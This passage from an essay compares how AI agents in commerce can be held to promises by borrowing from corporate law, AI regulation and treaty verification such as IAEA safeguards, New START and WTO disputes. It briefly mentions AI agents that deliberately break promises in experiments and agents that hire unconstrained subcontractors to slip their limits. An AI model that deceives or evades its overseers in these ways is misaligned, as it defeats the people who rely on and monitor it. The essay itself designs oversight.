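The framework is weakest where its terms need interpretation. Software can compare $3,600 with $3,000, but it can't reliably decide whether a subcontractor's delay was excusable. Blycha and colleagues say the framework is limited by badly drafted instruments and by participants outside it, and they leave a formal threat model and real-world testing as open questions. Subcontracting makes outside participants a serious problem, because an agent that stays within its own instrument may still hire one that has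 none.

### Rules for deploying firms in late 2026

In the European Union, the AI Act assigns duties to companies according to their role in supplying or using an AI system, however independently the system acts. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Vonk gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. This disclosure duty protects people, so it matters when the supplier's agent writes to the buyer's staff but not when it negotiates with the buyer's agent.

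The stricter rules for high-risk systems, including human oversight, have been postponed. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A bank's lending agents will therefore face these rules in 2027, while an ordinary translation agent will probably not face them at all.

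Singapore chose guidance over new legal duties. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, first published in January 2026, advises companies to limit an agent's powers before deployment, make named people accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life and help users act responsibly. It recommends human approval at important points and warns that people may approve too readily. Ignoring the framework is not itself illegal, though a court might treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

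The United States has no comprehensive federal law on agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that existing American law can't hold the agents themselves responsible. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

In the most closely watched American case, Perplexity's shopping agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. In March 2026, a federal court ordered Perplexity to stop. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) took this as a sign that a user's consent might not be enough. On 4 August, an appeals court set the order aside. According to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, the first court treated Perplexity as a separate visitor that needed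 Amazon's permission, like a friend sent to shop for the customer. The appeals court instead treated the agent as an extension of the customer, partly because it ran on the customer's own computer.

Goryachev notes that the appeals ruling isn't a final decision in the case. Its reasoning also may not extend to an agent that runs in its developer's data centre. A buyer's permission may therefore not be enough for an agent to use a translation marketplace, so the buyer should check the marketplace's terms.

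## What the law between states offers agents, and where it falls short

If a supplier ignores a court's order to pay, officials can seize money from its bank account. Most promises between governments cannot be enforced this way. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no officers to enforce its judgments. Governments still make treaties on trade, weapons and fishing, and usually keep them. AI agents that deal with strangers in an open environment similarly lack a strong enforcer, so the methods states use may also help them.

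### How treaties work without an enforcer

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A head of government or foreign minister can commit a state. Other negotiators usually have to show a document called "full powers", which serves the same purpose as an agent's signed credential. Once committed, a state can rarely get out of the treaty by arguing that its minister broke domestic rules, much as a supplier can't rely on a spending limit it never disclosed. But a state can refuse to join. India, Pakistan and (by nearly all accounts) Israel have nuclear weapons, and none of them has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

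Reciprocity gives members a reason to keep their word, because if a state seriously breaches a treaty, the others may stop observing it too. Suppose the two translation agencies that promised to proofread for each other do so repeatedly. In each exchange, each agency earns $100 if both keep the promise and nothing if both break it. If only one breaks it, that agency earns $200. Once an agency notices a breach, it stops cooperating for good. After each exchange, another follows with probability *p*.

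An agency that always keeps its promise can expect 100/(1 − *p*) in total. One that cheats for *n* exchanges before the other notices can expect 200(1 − *pⁿ*)/(1 − *p*) and nothing afterwards. Keeping the promise is at least as profitable as cheating when *pⁿ* ≥ ½.

| Exchanges before the other side notices | Chance of a further exchange must be at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 5 | 87% |
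| 12 | 94% |

Fast detection therefore allows cooperation between parties that are less sure of dealing with each other again. Neighbouring states can be almost certain of dealing with each other next year, but an agent that disappears after one job has a *p* close to zero.

Reciprocity doesn't suit every promise. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the use of chemical weapons even against a state that has used them, and a buyer whose supplier leaks its pages gains nothing by leaking the supplier's. States can instead retaliate in another area, for example by freezing assets, as long as the response is proportionate and doesn't involve force. Retaliation usually does some harm to the state that carries it out, too.

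Many treaties also let members leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal, then went ahead with it in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. An exit clause weakens the promise, but some governments wouldn't sign without one. Leaving or cheating can damage a state's reputation, though other governments may still trust it on unrelated matters. A country that exceeds its fishing quota, for example, can still be a trusted military ally.

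### Counting nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they don't divert material from power stations and laboratories. In 2024, the IAEA applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites.

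The basic method is stocktaking. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines material unaccounted for as

MUF = *PB* + *X* − *Y* − *PE*

where *PB* is the stock at the beginning, *X* what came in, *Y* what went out and *PE* the stock at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 60 kg and then measures 88 kg, 2 kg is missing from the accounts. When inspectors can count separate items, such as fuel rods, the result should be zero. Plants that process powders and liquids hardly ever get zero, because no measurement is exact.

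A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The IAEA's glossary lists an expected error of about 1% in the material accounts of plants that separate plutonium from used fuel. If such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the standard error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of the years when nothing is missing, the plant would have to lose about 260 kg before they had a 95% chance of noticing from the accounts alone. The IAEA therefore adds cameras, seals and interim checks.

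Inspectors also have to notice a diversion in time. According to the glossary, a well-prepared state could turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, pure uranium compounds in one to three weeks, and material in used fuel in one to three months. These times help determine how often inspectors visit. Funding also limits inspections. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. Adopting the lower figure would require about twice as many inspections, and the IAEA is already short of funds.

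Iran is the hardest current case. Its parliament and president suspended cooperation with the agency after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60%, this would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month. Seventeen months after the attacks, inspectors had no access to the bombed sites, and the stock remained unaccounted for. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

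Because of the safeguards, every government knew that nobody could vouch for the uranium any longer. But the IAEA can't force its way into a site. Its board can report a state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

Accounting also covers only the material a state declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. The agency responded with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities. Each state decides whether to accept it. Iran signed it in 2003, applied it for two periods, and stopped in 2021.

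### New START: lists, spot checks and an expiry date

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each gave the other a detailed list of its missiles, bombers and bases, updated it twice a year, and reported changes in between. Every missile had its own identification number. According to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*, each side could also carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year.

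Up to ten of those inspections could take place at bases with deployed weapons. The inspectors named a base at short notice, and the host country had to stop moving missiles there. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. If one missile in ten had carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one of these missiles, and thirty checks over three years would have had a 96% chance. A small quota therefore made large-scale cheating risky while keeping the intrusion acceptable to both militaries.

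Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation over Western support for Ukraine, but did not withdraw (The Moscow Times, 2026). Russia stopped sending data, notifications and missile-test measurements, and the United States then withheld its own (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). This reciprocity left both sides knowing less. A buyer whose supplier stops sending progress reports would do better to hold back the next payment than to stop sending information of its own.

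Putin offered in September 2025 to keep observing the treaty's limits if the United States did too. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments did not agree to do so, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms-control talks and set no timetable. There were still no negotiations in December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

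Trump wants China to join the next nuclear arms treaty. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. The United States and Russia are no longer bound by their last treaty, but they can still watch each other's missile bases by satellite. A buyer has no comparable way to watch its subcontractor's computers.

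### The chemical inspections nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, possessing and using chemical weapons. Because many ordinary chemicals could also be used to make weapons, members declare the plants that make or use them, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check the declarations. The OPCW normally plans 241 industrial inspections a year, but it planned only 200 in 2024 and 200 in 2025. Inspectors pay the most attention to the most dangerous chemicals. A country may make agents such as sarin at a single small facility, for purposes like research into protection, and inspectors visit that facility twice a year on average, according to the American Chemical Society.

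Any member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any site in that state, declared or not, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and has to let it into the site within 108 hours of its arrival. The host can cover sensitive equipment, but it has no right to refuse the inspection. NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* adds that the OPCW's Executive Council can block a request by a three-quarters majority. That takes 31 of the council's 41 members. In the Security Council, by contrast, one permanent member can veto action.

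No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW's staff still keep a team ready because member states have asked them to since 2003 (OPCW 2022). Even Syria did not face one. OPCW investigators, working under separate arrangements, concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017, four years after Syria joined the convention, and the members suspended its voting rights in 2021.

The threat of an inspection may deter some cheating, but that is hard to show when nobody uses the right to request one. A request amounts to a public accusation. The state making it may have to reveal what its spies know, could face a request in return, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. A translation marketplace that lets buyers demand an audit of a supplier could have the same problem. It could mostly avoid this by auditing one contract in a hundred at random, since buyers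 would then not have to accuse anyone.

### Retaliation with permission

The World Trade Organization (WTO) tries to keep retaliation under control. If one member thinks that another's tariffs or subsidies break the rules, the dispute is supposed to go like this:

1. The two governments hold talks.
2. If the talks fail, the complaining state asks for a panel of experts. The other state can block the first request but not the second.
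3. The panel's ruling takes effect unless somebody appeals or every member, including the winner, rejects it.
4. The losing state gets a reasonable time to comply.
5. If it doesn't, the winner can get permission to retaliate, up to the value of the harm.

In 2019, arbitrators let the United States retaliate against up to about $7.5 billion of European trade a year over subsidies to Airbus. A year later, they let the European Union retaliate against up to about $4 billion of American trade a year over subsidies to Boeing. These limits on retaliation make it less likely that the two sides will keep escalating.

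Permission to retaliate helps a small country much less. Antigua and Barbuda won a case about online gambling against the United States and could retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but taxing American imports would mainly have hurt its own shoppers, so the arbitrators let it suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property. WTO remedies also generally don't cover past harm, so a state can break the rules for the several years that a case takes and owe nothing for that period. By contrast, a translation buyer who wins in court can claim compensation for past harm.

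The WTO's appeal stage has stopped working. Its Appellate Body should have seven members and needs three to hear a case, but the United States has blocked new appointments. The body has not heard an appeal since 2019, and its last member's term ended in November 2020. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies. This was the 102nd attempt, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, arguing that the body had invented obligations members never agreed to.

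A WTO ruling can't take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can now block it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The United States did this in February 2026, after a panel ruled against some of its clean-energy tax credits (Kanth (2026), *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but this helps only when both sides of a dispute have agreed to it. Arbitration clauses for agents should therefore name a substitute in case the first arbitrator can't act, and an appeal that nobody can hear shouldn't suspend the decision.

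### Do states keep hard promises or only easy ones?

In *On Compliance* (1993), Chayes and Chayes argue that states mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign. Governments negotiate terms that suit them, and their officials then follow the rules by habit, because reconsidering every obligation would take too much effort. Chayes and Chayes attribute most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money and staff, or the time a government needs to change what its citizens and companies do. They therefore favour clearer rules, regular reports and technical help over sanctions, which are costly and often arrive late. An IAEA booklet on safeguards similarly suggests that deterrence matters in very few cases, if any.

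Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that high compliance may only mean that states promised little. They define the depth of a treaty as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. States usually gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. States that can't punish each other may settle for shallow treaties and keep them.

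Suppose 100 suppliers promise to use a spelling checker that all of them already use. Compliance is 100%, but the promise has changed nothing. Now suppose they promise to have a person revise every page, which only 20 of them did before, and 70 keep the promise. Compliance is only 70%, but 50 more suppliers now have a person revise every page.

Downs and his co-authors are right that a compliance rate alone is poor evidence, but that doesn't show that every deep agreement needs heavy retaliation. *Regime Design Matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compared two sets of rules against oil pollution from tankers. Captains often ignored limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could catch them. Owners did install expensive equipment that reduced discharges, because inspectors could see whether a ship had it, and a ship without it could lose the certificates it needed to trade.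 The equipment rules still relied on a penalty, but it was easy to apply because violations were easy to see.

In experiments, AI agents have broken some promises because they forgot them and others deliberately. Better records could prevent forgetting, but clearer wording probably won't stop deliberate breaches. A required payment system that blocks overspending is easier to check than a promise to spend carefully, just as required equipment on a tanker is easy to check.

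### What carries over to agents

Reciprocity and reputation can work between states because states are few and rarely disappear. The United Nations has 193 members, nearly all of which will still exist in ten years, and none can escape a bad record by starting again as a copy of itself. Agents are numerous and easy to replace, so these mechanisms work between them only if each agent's record is tied to a long-lasting principal.

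Stocktaking can reveal that something was taken only if taking it removes it from the store, as with plutonium. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a count wouldn't reveal it. A buyer can therefore use stocktaking to keep track of money, computing time and single-use credentials, but not to check whether its documents have been copied.

Speed is a bigger difficulty. Discovering missing uranium within a month may be soon enough, but an agent with an $8,000 budget can spend it in seconds. The IAEA's principle is that detection should come before the damage is complete, and no schedule of inspections would be fast enough to achieve that here. The buyer needs limits that block a payment before it is made.

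New START's lists and spot checks seem the easiest to borrow. A supplier could declare which agents, models and subcontractors it uses, give each an identifier, and let the buyer check a few at random. Cryptographic tools could replace some of these checks. As with undeclared nuclear sites, the buyer would still need some way to look for subcontractors missing from the list.

Agents also have an advantage over states, because courts can reach their principals. If the buyer can sue the supplier, it doesn't have to retaliate. If the two are in different countries, the New York Convention of 1958 may help. More than 170 states have agreed under it that their courts will enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. A Canadian buyer that wins an arbitration against a Vietnamese translation company can ask a Vietnamese court to collect the money. The convention may be the most useful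 thing the law between states offers agents' principals today, but it only helps against a named principal with assets.

Methods that don't rely on an enforcer matter most when the principal can't be found, has no assets to seize, or is a government. Where a court can act, these methods are a poor substitute for it.

The table compares the three systems. The column on agent protocols includes the credentials, logs and escrow programs that people can add to the protocols, but few current deployments have all of these.

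| | Agent protocols | Law of firms | Law between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is a party** | Any agent with an address or key, even if nobody knows its principal | People and registered organisations | States that consent |
| **How a party grants authority** | Credentials that software checks and holders can narrow | Appointment, instructions, or conduct that outsiders can reasonably rely on | Ratification, or signature by a minister or a negotiator with full powers |
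| **Who monitors** | The delegator, a platform or other agents | Managers, directors, auditors and regulators | Other states, and inspectors whom the state admits |
| **What counts as proof** | Signatures, logs and results that a program can check | Documents, witnesses and experts, which a court weighs | Declarations, measurements, inspections and satellite images |
| **What follows breach** | Automatic loss of a payment, stake or access | Damages, court orders and seizure of assets | Suspended obligations, retaliation, lost reputation or nothing |
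| **What fills gaps** | Nothing, unless the parties name an arbitrator | Courts, using trade custom, past dealings and reasonable expectations | Negotiation and later practice, or a court if both states consent |
| **Who changes the rules** | Standards bodies, platforms and developers | Legislatures and courts, or the parties for their own contract | The member states, usually each for itself |
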